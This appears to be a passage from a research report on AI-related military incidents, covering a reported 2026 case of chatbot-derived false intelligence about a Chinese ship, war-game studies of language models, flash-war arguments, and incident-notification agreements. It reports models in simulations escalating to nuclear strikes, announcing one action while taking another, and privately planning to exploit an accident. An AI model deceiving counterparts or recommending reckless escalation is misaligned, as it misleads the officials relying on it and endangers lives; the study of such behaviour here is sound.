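The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN. Centcom did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The type of chatbot may matter less than the cargo, because the internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones, according to a former senior official who spoke to CNN. The published accounts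 call the ship Chinese but do not make clear whether it flew China's flag, and CNN did not say where it was going.

Later articles, some as late as November, retell CNN's story without adding a confirmation or denial from either government. There may still be an inquiry, since the Pentagon could keep an investigation involving intercepted signals secret. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* qualifies its assessment of the risks with "if true", and that caution is still appropriate.

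### Errors in the retelling

Some later articles changed the facts. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, citing an analysis in the American magazine The National Interest, dates the event to 26 September. The date cannot be right, because CNN had published its story eight days earlier. It is unclear whether the magazine or the newspaper made the mistake. An Arabic article on Head Topics, *Warnings of military escalation between Washington and Beijing because of AI errors*, repeats the date as fact.

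Someone compiling a database from these articles might enter the close call twice, once in spring and once in autumn. The autumn entry would be dated one day after Washington announced a channel with Beijing for AI incidents, so the channel would seem to have failed immediately.

Other changes make the evidence look stronger than it is. The Indian Express and TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* attribute "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to different people, although one person said both. The more alarming claim therefore seems to come from a second witness who supports the first. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) is shorter but more accurate, and keeps both the spring date and the single source.

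The reported danger also grew as the story was retold. The summary of Campbell (2026), *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, turned a planned boarding into a near attack. According to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, the false intelligence "almost started World War III". In late October a tabloid article, RadarOnline's *AI Military Mishap Fuels Fears of Accidental Global Conflict* (2026), added jets armed with missiles, a ship headed for Iran and a plan to destroy the ship. A researcher using the tabloid would record a planned attack on a ship supplying Iran, while one using AFP would record a planned boarding of a ship with an unknown destination.

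### What the formatting did

The intelligence report similarly separated the chatbot's conclusion from its source. Military decision-makers are used to treating the report's standard format as reliable, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. Officials learned of the chatbot's role only when they examined the report more closely, which suggests that the document didn't clearly disclose it.

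Reformatting a chatbot's answer can remove its uncertainty. Suppose a ship's manifest lists 40 vacuum pumps. Asked about them, a chatbot answers that uranium enrichment plants use such pumps, so the ship may be carrying parts for a weapons programme. Asked next to put this into the standard format, it writes, "The vessel is carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme." The manifest recorded the pumps, and the chatbot inferred their possible purpose, using "may" to mark the inference as uncertain. The finished report presents that inference as a fact, although nobody has learned anything new about the ship.

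It is not known whether the real chatbot's answer was hedged. Chatbots often produce false statements without hedging, and if this one did, there was no "may" for the formatting to remove. But the formatting would still have hidden where the claim came from. A commander will probably ask what a claim is based on if it is attributed to a chatbot, but is less likely to ask if the same claim appears in a document that looks like a trained analyst's work.

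Mixing in signals intelligence probably made the source harder to trace. An intercept might have contained a mention of nuclear components, or only the ship's position. The position alone would not have been evidence about the cargo, but including it could have made the whole report look better supported. Readers would have needed to know the source of each statement to tell which was the case.

Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine* says the analyst unintentionally "laundered" invented data into a military directive. "Laundered" fairly describes the effect, but an intelligence report is not a directive, since commanders still had to decide whether to act on it.

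American agencies already knew that such tools invent things. Fortune (2024) described Osiris, a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tool that wrote annotated summaries of open-source data, and the agency's technology chief was warning about invented output at the time. Annotations let a reader trace a claim back to a document, but they help less if a later step removes them or if the document is secret and the reader can't access it.

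One of CNN's sources said that similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies since these tools became common. A single anonymous remark cannot establish how often this happens, but TechRadar reported that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. It is not known whether the analyst used that platform. If there were 30 million prompts and only one in 100,000 put a false claim into a report, other people would have to catch 300 such reports.

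### The false statement, the missing check and the decision to board

"AI hallucination", the common term for a chatbot's invented output, describes only the false statement about the cargo. The near-boarding also required people to pass the statement on without adequate checking and commanders to decide to act on it.

Even the false statement could have had more than one cause. Business Today says the chatbot made up the components. According to the Azerbaijani agency, CNN reported that the chatbot inaccurately identified the material on board, which could also mean that it misinterpreted a real entry in the manifest. Checking the manifest would have exposed an invented item. But the manifest would have appeared to support a misinterpretation of a real one, so the analyst would have needed a nuclear engineer to catch the error.

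The statement needed checking even if the chatbot was usually right. Very few ships carry nuclear weapons components, so most reports of such a cargo would probably be false, as with missile warnings. The statement would have been more likely to be true if the analyst already had good reason to suspect this ship. But the war may have made it too easy to believe, since Washington had vowed to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons.

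It is unclear what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation, or whether the analyst suspected it was wrong. Intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI puts analysts under pressure to produce and share information faster, and that there is no single set of rules for using these tools. This could be a case of automation bias, but there is not enough evidence to say so with confidence. The mistake would be different if the analyst tried to check the cargo and failed, if the analyst never tried, or if the agency sent the report out without a second reader.

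The decision to board would have been open to question even if the report had been true. Commanders could have followed the ship, asked Beijing about it or waited for it to reach a port. They may have considered all of these, and a real shipment of weapons components might have justified the risk. Even with better software, commanders would still have to judge whether it is wise to put armed Americans on a Chinese ship.

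The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with catching the false report, but does not explain why they took a closer look. If someone always reviews the underlying intelligence before a boarding, the check worked as intended, though very late. But if the review happened only because one officer was curious, the next false report might get through.

Based on CNN's account, this was probably an AI-triggered incident. The evidence is stronger than in the Minab case because there is no sign that anyone suspected nuclear components before the chatbot identified them. The classification remains uncertain because an analyst without the chatbot might have misread the manifest in the same way.

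### An intended act on a false premise

The labels for the event depend partly on whether the boarding went ahead.

| Label | As CNN reported it | If the boarding had gone ahead |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Yes | Yes |
| Misread-trigger event | Yes | Yes |
| Close call | Yes | No, once anyone used force |
| Accidental event | No | No |
| Escalatory event | Unclear | Yes |
| Unintended engagement | No | Yes, if the boarding party used force |

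The incident is a "misread-trigger event" only in a slightly loose sense, because carrying weapons parts is not an attack. But US forces did mistake a harmless cargo for a serious threat and begin to respond. Whether the incident was "escalatory" is unclear, because the published accounts don't show whether the ship's crew or the Chinese government noticed the aircraft. If neither did, the preparations can hardly have escalated any conflict with China.

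The boarding could not have been an accidental event, because no weapon went off by mistake and commanders meant to send a team to this particular ship. Like the pilot who mistakes a hospital for a barracks, they would have acted deliberately on a mistaken belief.

A boarding would not have fit clearly into any one of RAND's three kinds of escalation. It would have been deliberate if commanders knew that it would anger Beijing and accepted this in order to stop the cargo. It would have been inadvertent if they failed to see how seriously China would take it. RAND also counts attacks on wrong targets as accidental escalation, and a harmless ship is arguably a wrong target. Anyone who has to choose one category will record either the intention or the mistake, but not both.

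The Dutch policy brief of 2018 covers the same combination in its category for nuclear use that is intended but based on incorrect assumptions. The idea also applies outside nuclear weapons, and the planned boarding fits it well as an intended act on a false premise. A record should have one entry for whether people intended the act and another for whether what they believed was true. The second entry also helps identify the remedy, which in this case was for someone to check the cargo claim before the commanders gave the order. Threats of punishment would not have stopped commanders who thought they were preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and a mechanical safety device would not have helped either.

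### Whether it "almost started a war"

A boarding would have been deliberate, and the Chinese government would have seen it that way. Armed Americans with air support would have taken control of a Chinese ship on their commanders' orders. The navy in the fishing-boat example could truthfully say that nobody had chosen to fire, but the US government could have said only that it chose to board because of a false report. The Chinese government could not have checked this explanation, and might have suspected that the chatbot was an excuse for a search the Americans wanted to make anyway.

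China's response is much harder to predict. Several people support the source's claim that the boarding nearly happened. The source's further claim, that it would probably have led to war, is one person's opinion, and someone can know a great deal about an American operation without knowing how China's leaders would react to it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* is more moderate, saying that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident and could have led to a broader conflict in the wrong circumstances.

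A real seizure that spring gives some idea of how China might have responded. On 19 April President Trump announced that the US Navy had seized the Touska, an Iranian-flagged cargo ship, in the Gulf of Oman. The crew had refused to stop, so the Navy blew a hole in the engine room and boarded. According to Pulse Nigeria's *US says seized Iranian ship was carrying Chinese chemicals*, the ship was reportedly carrying chemicals from China that Iran could use to make ballistic missiles. Trump suggested that the cargo might be "a gift from China". SAN's *Trump says ship seized by US had ‘gift from China’ for Iran* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman rejecting "any false association and speculation". A meeting between the American and Chinese governments remained scheduled for mid-May.

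The seizure of Chinese goods and a public accusation therefore drew only a verbal protest from Beijing. But the Touska flew the Iranian flag, and Iran responded with drone attacks on US Navy ships, although it was already at war with the United States. China might have reacted more strongly if troops had boarded one of its own ships, especially if they had killed a Chinese sailor.

Chinese comments on CNN's story are also of limited help. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, quoted Chinese analysts but no government statement. The analysts called for cooperation with the United States on AI safety, and one urged agencies to check information against several sources. They were discussing an operation cancelled months earlier, so their calm is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would have behaved if American troops had been on board.

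A boarding would have had one advantage over a military response to a false missile warning. The Americans would have searched the ship and discovered that the report was wrong, which would have given them a reason to leave quickly and explain themselves. But by then they would have taken over the ship with no cargo to justify it, and China would have had a real grievance.

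## Escalation without malfunction in war games with AI

The chatbot in the Chinese ship case apparently got a fact wrong, but a decision aid can also make a conflict worse while working as designed. Real incidents of this kind are hard to find because an inquiry has no fault to trace, and a leader who took the aid's advice will probably call the decision their own. Most of the evidence therefore comes from war games, in which people or software play governments in an invented crisis.

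### Eight invented countries

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), large language models ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. One model played all eight countries in each game. Each day it picked each country's actions from a list of 27, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model summarised the consequences. Some countries had goals that conflicted with those of others. The researchers did not tell the models that this was a simulation. They tested five models from three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran ten games for each combination, or 150 in all.

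They scored every action by its severity:

score = 2ˣ − 4, with x running from 1 (de-escalation) to 6 (nuclear attack)

Peace talks therefore score −2, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear attack 60. A country's score for the day is the sum of the scores for its actions. The games with a neutral start produced these averages:

| Model | Escalation score | Violent, non-nuclear share of actions | Nuclear actions per game |
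|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.87 | 2.00% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 9.78 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.79 | 0.03% | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.44 | 2.58% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.10 | 5.65% | 20.4 |

GPT-4-Base is a raw version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, so it says little about products on sale. But all five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation from any starting point. In some games the score rose by more than half in a single day. The countries also kept building up their armed forces, although disarmament was on the list. Average scores were higher at the end than at the beginning in every group, but most of these differences were not statistically significant. The largest rise was GPT-3.5's, from 10.15 to 26.02. (The paper calls this 256 per cent, but it is an increase of 156 per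 cent.)

The average score is a poor guide to which model is dangerous, and a government that bought the model with the lowest score would have bought the wrong one. GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat because it took about three times as many actions, and its posturing and non-violent pressure added up. It committed no violent acts, while Llama-2-Chat sometimes used nuclear weapons. Percentages can also mislead. Nuclear attacks made up only 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, but it took hundreds of actions per game, so it averaged more than one nuclear attack per game, though a few games may account for most of them.

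The researchers also asked the models to write out their reasoning. GPT-4-Base once justified a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5's reasoning was more conventional, and in one game it recommended a full nuclear attack to remove a rival's new arsenal. Rivera and colleagues suspect that the models learned from scholarly literature that covers how conflicts escalate more than how they calm down, but they did not test this.

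### Experts and models after a misfire

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared how models and national security experts advised an American president in a fictional crisis with China in 2026. They recruited 214 experts, who played in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated teams of advisers in separate games, with 80 games for each version of the set-up. Two of the researchers had also worked on the eight-country study, so the two papers are not fully independent.

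In the first move, Chinese militia boats crowd an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near Taiwan. The ships have a new AI-enabled defence system, and the teams recommend rules for using it. In the second move, the system fires on the boats and causes heavy Chinese casualties. This happens whatever the team recommended, because the president has decided to use the weapon. The organisers told every team that the system had not performed as intended. The game therefore contains an accident much like the fishing-boat shooting, followed by a decision on how to respond, and nothing needs to malfunction in that second stage.

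Every team played a version of the game with the misfire, so its effect on the players' behaviour cannot be determined. The organisers varied China's reaction. In one version Beijing expressed outrage but called for calm, and in the other it moved to take control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan. This changed the responses of both experts and models. The experts' first-move advice, however, did not detectably depend on whether the weapon assessed threats correctly 70–85 per cent or 95–99 per cent of the time. With only 48 teams, a modest effect could have gone undetected, but giving both weapons the same rules suggests that the experts made little use of the error rate. The list of responses to the misfire had no entry for admitting the mistake or compensating the families, so a team that wanted to do so had to tick "diplomacy" or put it in the written plan.

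Ninety-four per cent of the expert teams that had chosen aggressive actions in the first move did so again in the second, and 65 per cent of those that had chosen de-escalatory actions turned aggressive after the misfire. This switch to aggression occurred in 73 per cent of cases for GPT-4, within the margin of error of the experts' result, and in about 85 per cent for the other two models. These percentages are high partly because Lamparth and colleagues counted deterrence, defence and even gathering foreign intelligence as aggressive, although a cautious government would want intelligence after such a shooting. The comparison between experts and models is more reliable, since the same coding applied to all of them.

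GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models did not imitate the experts better. The simulated advisers also hardly ever disagreed, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing every adviser on a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team chose. Such a simulation would therefore be a poor way for an official to hear opposing views.

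### Payne's nuclear crises and the accident rule

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 games between three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash), including one game for each model against a copy of itself. The two sides were invented nuclear powers loosely based on the early Cold War. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Neither side saw the other's action until both had chosen.

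Payne added a rule for accidents. When a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, there was a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident was told about it, and its opponent saw just the harsher action. There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games.

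All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents involving GPT-5.2. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, and the rule moved this up one step. In the other, it had chosen several strikes with tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for battlefield use), and the rule moved this up three steps. The label "accidental" is correct for the last stage of both wars, but it would hide GPT-5.2's earlier decision to escalate seriously. Payne's own paper makes the opposite mistake in some footnotes, which record that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war, although Payne explains in the text that it did not. He had a complete log of every decision, which an investigator of a real incident will rarely have.

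No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, even though the prompts invited it to consider doing so. Some models saw an advantage in the accident. Gemini, for example, reasoned privately that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was and that it could exploit this. Opponents interpreted accidents as deliberate. After an accidental escalation by Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote of its opponent's "consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's acts by their character and overlooking their circumstances.

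That verdict may be a little harsh. By a rough count from Payne's percentages, the models went well beyond their announced action about 105 times, and there were only 46 accidents, so an opponent who assumed that such a move was deliberate would have been right more than half the time. The mistake was to ignore the possibility of an accident altogether, since accidents could have explained up to two in five of these moves. The models' frequent deception also made real accidents harder to recognise, which none of them seems to have considered.

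At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most accommodating choice models made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward in games without a deadline, but typically went as far as threatening to destroy cities in games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

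### What a different prompt achieves

Elbaum and Panter tried to reduce escalation with changes that need no technical skill. They repeated the neutral version of the eight-country game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and played ten games with each setting. One change lowered the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The others each added about 50 words or fewer to the prompt.

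| Setting | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

The instruction to think about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had occurred about six times in the ten original games. It reduced escalation much more than a summary of research on escalation did, which lowered the score by only 8 per cent. Some escalation remained under every setting. On the last day, the average score was 11.1 with the original prompt and 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction.

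Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. They consider Mistral-7B a hard test because they expected a small model with little safety training to escalate quickly. But its original score of 6.37 was well below those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the same scenario, so the test may have been easier than they thought. As they acknowledge, they also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A model that always recommended giving in would therefore have scored very well.

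The results show that the prompt's writer has considerable influence over how harsh the advice is. A careless or hawkish prompt could presumably raise the scores just as easily. Even an instruction meant to restrain a model can have the opposite effect. Lamparth and colleagues compared games with and without the president's three priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. GPT-3.5 chose to fire on the Chinese boats more often when the prompt included these priorities, by about 17 percentage points, perhaps because protecting lives came first. An investigator of a real incident would therefore need the exact prompt and settings as well as the model's name.

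### The flash war argument

In a "flash war", automated systems on two sides would respond to each other so quickly that fighting would spread before anyone could intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares briefly fell by more than 9 per cent. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, is built around this comparison. It attributes the crash to a large sale of futures contracts that led trading programs to sell rapidly to one another, with each fall in price setting off more selling. Each program was doing roughly what its owner wanted, which was to avoid losses.

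Two opposing patrol drones could start an exchange of fire without any component failing. One drone might move into a better firing position because the other has come close. The second drone's software classifies this move as preparation for an attack and switches on its targeting radar. The first drone then fires, and shore batteries on both sides join in.

In a simple model of such a spiral, each system replies with k times the force it has just met. After n replies, the force is kⁿ times what it was at the start, so it grows only if k is greater than 1. If k is 1.1, 50 replies multiply the force by about 117. If k is 0.9, they reduce it to about half of 1 per cent. At two seconds per reply, both sequences last 100 seconds. The speed of the replies determines whether people have time to step in, but whether they need to depends on the rules for replying. One side can sometimes stop the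 spiral alone. If one navy's systems reply with 1.1 times the force and the other's with 0.8 times, each full round multiplies the force by 0.88, and the exchange dies out.

Restraint only works if the opponent is reacting to what it receives. An opponent that attacks regardless will exploit it, as GPT-5.2's opponents did in Payne's games without a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its no-deadline games against other models.

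The flash crash is good evidence that programs can together produce a result none of their owners wanted, even in a heavily regulated market. It also gives reason to doubt that a human supervisor is a sufficient safeguard, because investors made the fall worse by selling their own holdings in alarm. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law adds that a commander with only minutes to respond to a warning of invasion might approve whatever the software proposed.

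The comparison is weaker in other respects. Trading programs were allowed to trade without human approval, whereas American policy requires human judgement over the use of force. Ships and missiles also take time to move, and a stock exchange can cancel trades after they are made. The argument also depends on high-speed trading having caused the crash. The article names it as the main driver but concedes that the definitive cause "remains elusive".

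None of the war games tested speed, so they do not fill the gap. In Rivera's games, countries took one turn a day, and in Payne's, the models moved at the same time. The sudden jumps in Rivera's scores are evidence of unpredictability, which would make a flash war harder to prevent, but not of one side's software acting faster than the other side's officers could respond.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a survey of the arguments about AI and nuclear risk, finds too little evidence to judge them empirically. It also describes a slower route to nuclear escalation. Governments that fear losing a very fast conventional war might decide in advance to launch nuclear weapons on warning, or to let local commanders launch them. It counters that leaders want to keep control over escalation and that armed forces want systems that work. States confident that their nuclear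 forces would survive a first strike also have less reason to take such risks. If so, the danger is greatest among nuclear states that feel vulnerable.

Stock exchanges use "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices move too fast. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a treaty that would build something similar into military AI. If a measure of the fighting rose too quickly, offensive systems would pause or scale back, while sensors would keep running. The main difficulty, which the Center recognises, is that nobody controls a battlefield the way an exchange controls its market. An aggressor could also keep its attacks just below the threshold, and each side would have to trust that the other's systems would stop.

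### Scripts, stakes and older models

The strongest reason to doubt Payne's results is the rules of his game. The side that takes the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead in territory wins. A concession therefore brings a model closer to defeat, so it is not very surprising that no model made one. Some of the stories also encouraged escalation. In one, the models were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. But the rules do not explain everything, because in one game GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In the same story, Claude and Gemini were threatening cities within 16 turns.

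Because models are sensitive to prompts, it is hard to say how escalatory a model is in general. Elbaum and Panter cite a study in which Jensen and colleagues put 400 scenarios to seven models and found them most aggressive when playing the United States or the United Kingdom. Rivera and colleagues say that their own results depend on their particular set-up. A defence ministry would learn more from testing a model with the prompts its staff use than from any published ranking.

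Nobody dies in a war game, so both people and models may act more boldly than they would in a real crisis. Lamparth's experts had no more at stake than the models did. Telling GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the advisers were only role-playing did not change the results. People can also escalate with a tool that works. *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* describes a war game in which Schneider gave players a cyber weapon for use against an enemy's nuclear command system. Players were warned that the weapon's effects were uncertain, but those in a desperate position ignored the warning, especially if they knew little about nuclear strategy. Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot show that his models were quicker to use nuclear weapons than people would have been under the same rules.

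The models in the 2024 studies are now old, and Payne expected newer versions to replace the ones he tested soon. His models used nuclear weapons far more often than GPT-4 did in Rivera's games, but this does not show that models have become more aggressive. His games began with two nuclear powers in a crisis, while many of Rivera's began in peace. He also ran only 21 games, which he says is too few for firm statistics on every finding.

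A larger gap is that none of these experiments tested whether an official would take a model's advice. The models either acted alone or imitated a whole team. With a real decision aid, aggressive advice escalates a conflict only if someone accepts it, and the games provide no estimate of how often that would happen.

### Whether harsh advice is an error

Lamparth and colleagues designed their crisis so that no choice, including doing nothing, was best. A model that recommended a harsher response than the experts did was therefore not necessarily wrong.

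In one of Payne's games, two countries were competing for mining permits, and whoever held more territory after 15 turns would get them all. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", chose a limited nuclear strike and won. That was the right move under the game's scoring, but almost any real government would consider a nuclear strike over mining permits insane. The instructions gave the model a contest to win and set no limit on what winning was worth, so whoever wrote them was at least partly at fault.

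Some parts of a recommendation, such as the forecast behind it, can still be right or wrong whatever one thinks of force. In another of Payne's games, Claude was well ahead on the second-to-last turn and predicted that GPT-5.2 would at most stage a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won. A model also has a defect if it recommends talks in one run and a missile strike in the next on identical facts, and a government can establish this without deciding which answer was better. Disobeying a clear order is a defect too, but orders are often unclear. Under the president's three priorities, for example, firing on the boats might serve the first and violate the third.

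People may later judge an AI system's advice in a war game far too harsh even when it rests on correct facts and a reasonable forecast, follows the instructions, and is consistent across runs. This is a disagreement about how much risk to accept, and calling it a malfunction would send engineers looking for a fault that does not exist. If a government acts on such advice, the result is deliberate or inadvertent escalation without a technical fault.

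Developers could abuse this conclusion by using "it worked as designed" as a defence. A product can work as designed and still be unfit for its purpose, as the Vincennes displays arguably were. If a ministry buys a model to help keep crises under control and the model regularly recommends strikes, the ministry has good grounds to withdraw it, provided it wrote down that purpose beforehand. Otherwise, it can wait to see how a crisis turns out before deciding whether the model's advice was a fault or good judgement.

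## Telling the other side it was a mistake

None of the models in Payne's war games told an opponent that an escalation had been an accident. Governments sometimes do, and the rival then has to decide whether to believe them. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan and gave no public explanation for two days. Nothing suggests that AI played a part, but Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons, had to judge the launch without the facts. India later changed its account of the cause.

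### The BrahMos launch

On 10 March, Pakistan's military spokesman described the flight. Air-defence crews had picked up a fast object near Sirsa, in northern India, at 6.43 p.m. It first flew towards an Indian firing range, then turned north-west and crossed the border. It flew 124 kilometres through Pakistani airspace in less than four minutes before falling near the town of Mian Channu. He said it was unarmed. It damaged some property but hurt nobody. The missile's change of course made the flight look deliberate.

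India's defence ministry responded on 11 March, saying that a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had led to the accidental firing. It expressed regret and announced an inquiry. A few days later the defence minister assured Parliament that the missile system was reliable and safe, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's explanation.

In August the Indian Air Force blamed people instead. Its inquiry found that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them. One of them went to court, and Indian newspapers later reported more of the inquiry's findings from the government's filings. The crew had not unplugged the connectors between the missiles and the launcher, and had failed to stop the launcher's commander from firing.

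Under both explanations the launch was accidental, provided that nobody on the crew meant to fire the missile, but the remedies differ. A malfunction would have put every launcher of that type under suspicion, whereas a breach of procedure called for discipline and better training. If someone had fired on purpose, the launch would have been unauthorised, and India would have needed to find out who else might do the same. Pakistan's foreign ministry had raised this possibility in March, when it asked whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the missile. It also asked why the missile had turned, whether it could destroy itself in flight and why India had not told Pakistan at once. India never agreed to the joint investigation Pakistan wanted, and Pakistan rejected the August findings as inadequate.

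Pakistan did not retaliate. Bloomberg reported that it had prepared a similar missile to fire at India but held back because something about the launch seemed wrong. If that is right, the launch was also a misread-trigger event and a close call. India's explanation came two days later, so it cannot have been the reason for the restraint. Pakistani officers had only the physical evidence of one missile that did not explode and was not followed by another. They seem to have reasoned correctly from it, much as Petrov did about five missiles in 1983.

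A 2005 agreement between the two countries requires advance notice of ballistic missile tests, and a 2007 agreement requires immediate notice of accidents involving nuclear weapons. Neither covers a conventional cruise missile fired by mistake, so no agreement clearly obliged India to call. The two armies also have a hotline, which India did not use, according to Bloomberg. Indian officials may not have known yet what had happened, but they must have known very soon that a missile was missing, and they could have said so without knowing why.

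### Drones over Poland

On the night of 9 September 2025, during a large Russian air attack on Ukraine, about 20 drones crossed into Poland. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down several of them. Many of the 20 were Gerberas, cheap foam and plywood drones that Russia uses largely as decoys. There is no public evidence that AI steered any of the drones across the border.

This time the dispute over intent began within hours. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, called the flights a large-scale provocation, and his foreign minister said the drones had not strayed. Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to hit any targets in Poland and offered consultations. Belarus, Russia's ally, said jamming had made the drones lose their way. President Trump said it could have been a mistake, and Tusk publicly contradicted him. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, called Russia's behaviour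 reckless whether or not it was intentional.

The number of drones would be strong evidence against an accident if each had a small, independent chance of going astray, because 20 in one night would then be very unlikely. But jamming along one route could throw many drones off course together, just as one set of test data put the same false raid on three American screens in 1979. Ukraine counted more than 400 drones in the attack that night, so roughly one in 20 ended up in Poland. Outsiders would need the programmed routes to tell whether the drones were thrown off course by a common fault or sent to Poland deliberately. Russia had those routes, or could have reconstructed them, and did not publish them.

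A motive for a deliberate act is also easier to see with the drones than with the BrahMos missile. A government might send cheap drones over a border to find out how quickly NATO reacts, and this works better if it can plausibly say that they got lost. Landing a single unarmed missile near a Pakistani town achieves much less, although it could also test air defences. India's claim of an accident was therefore more believable than the one from Russia's side, even though India took longer to make it.

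Some communication did help. Belarus warned Poland that drones were approaching, and Poland's most senior general acknowledged the warning and said it had been useful. He did not have to trust Belarus about the cause, because Poland could check by radar whether the drones were there.

Early Polish accounts also contained a mistake. Officials blamed the drones for damage to a house in the village of Wyryki, but a Polish newspaper reported a week later that a missile from a Polish F-16 had probably hit it. The government answered that Russia was still responsible, because the fighter would not have fired without the drones. That is a reasonable position on blame, but investigators would still need to know why the missile failed.

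NATO sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern flank within days. It could do this without settling whether the incursion was deliberate, because extra defences are useful against both stray drones and deliberate probes, and they do not punish anyone for an accident.

### What the 1971 agreement requires

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to decide in advance which mistakes they would report to each other. Their agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, signed in September 1971, requires each side to notify the other immediately of several types of event if they carry some risk of nuclear war. Some errors by AI-enabled systems would fit these categories, but many would not.

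| Event in the 1971 agreement | An AI error that would fit | An AI error that probably would not |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation | Software releases a nuclear weapon that nobody ordered | A patrol drone sinks a fishing boat |
| Unidentified objects on missile warning systems | A warning model detects a rocket but cannot classify it | A warning model reports missiles where there is no object at all |
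| Signs of interference with warning systems or their communications | Operators find that an intruder has fed false data to a model | A model fails without an intruder, or the intruder leaves no trace |

The second category is the most relevant to false alarms, but its wording assumes a system that detects something and flags it as unidentified. A trained classifier may instead label everything with high confidence. If it labelled sunlit clouds as five missiles, operators would see an identified threat and would learn that the label was wrong only after checking it. The November 1979 alarm arguably fell outside the category too, since the sensors had detected nothing. That may be one reason Washington did not think it had to notify Moscow, although Brezhnev plainly thought it should have.

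Interference raises a similar problem, because a safety failure and an attack can look the same to an operator. The agreement refers only to "signs" of interference, so a cautious government could report an unexplained change in a model's output before it knew the cause. A government that read the agreement strictly might wait until it had established that an intruder was responsible.

A broader article covers other unexplained nuclear incidents. Each side must act to reduce the chance of misinterpretation, and either may ask the other for information. This right helps with AI errors because the state that owns the system may be the last to notice the mistake. The navy in the fishing-boat example might believe for a day that its drone had sunk an attacker. The rival, knowing its citizens were fishing, could alert the navy to the error with one question.

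The agreement still covers only nuclear risk, and China is not a party to it. It would not have covered the errors at Minab and over the Chinese ship, the Patriot shootdowns or the shot at the fishing boat unless the crisis had turned nuclear.

### The US-China channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, at the end of President Xi's state visit.

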